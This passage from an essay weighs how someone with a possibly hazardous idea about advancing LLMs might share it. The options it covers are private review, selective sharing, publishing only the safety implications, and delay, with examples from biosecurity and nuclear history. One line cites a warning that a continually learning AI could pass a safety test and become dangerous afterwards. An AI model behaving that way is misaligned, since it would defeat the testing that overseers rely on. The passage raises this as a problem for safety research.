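A commenter on the post offers a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The commenter had in mind the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who becomes more confident in a prediction when forecasters who usually disagree all arrive at it. A group can benefit from this only if its members keep forming their own opinions. Skeptics who followed the advice would work out their diagnoses separately and then decide together what to release, so they would need a way to discuss ideas without publishing them.

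### Between publishing and silence

Private review is the most obvious way. Esvelt and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields before they described a method of spreading an engineered gene through a wild population. The experts agreed that the method would be hard to misuse because the gene spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by a later change, and the team then published. For more dangerous work, Esvelt proposes that reviewers without conflicts of interest examine the plans confidentially before anyone does the experiments.

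A skeptic could ask five people to look for mistakes in a diagnosis before publishing it. If each has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, there is a 23 percent chance that it gets out, compared with certainty if it is published. But finding five suitable people is hard, because those best able to say whether an idea about LLMs would work are mostly at the companies that would build it, and those without a conflict of interest may lack the computers to test it.

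Sharing the idea with selected safety researchers for use in their own work has larger potential benefits and larger risks. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. In biology, it is fairly easy to tell a vaccine laboratory from a terrorist. Telling good actors from bad is harder in AI, because someone who studies how to control a new learning algorithm has to run it, and probably has to improve it first. Byrnes already suspects that many capabilities researchers sincerely believe they are doing safety work, so he might trust few of them with his diagnosis.

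Another option is to publish what the diagnosis implies for safety and leave out the mechanism. Esvelt suggests that the horsepox team could have reported how well its virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from. Byrnes similarly warns that a system that keeps learning might pass a safety test and become dangerous afterwards. Safety researchers can work on that problem without knowing how the system learns. This seems the best of the middle courses when the danger is vague or general. It works less well when the implication is surprising, because people will want to see the reasoning before they change their plans, and that may be the hazardous part.

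Delay is simpler to arrange. If the skeptic waits until laboratories have published something close to the idea, the chance of adding anything new might fall from 0.8 to 0.1, and the expected speed-up in the second case from 17 days to about 2. The skeptic would lose credit for being first, and the warning would leave less time to act. In 1974 American microbiologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss the risks, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines. They knew which kind of experiment to stop and could see who was doing it, whereas a skeptic who withholds an idea about LLMs doesn't know who else has it.

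Delay helps most when somebody can use the time to make the information harmless. The commenter who left their candidates unstated observed that experts usually do best to publicise a security flaw if someone can fix it, and asked what to do about one that nobody can fix. A new algorithm for AGI might be like that. Waiting could even make it more dangerous, because computing gets cheaper every year and more people could afford to run the algorithm when it came out. Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, after he noticed that splitting uranium atoms released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. He decided to tell nobody, although he correctly assumed that other physicists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.
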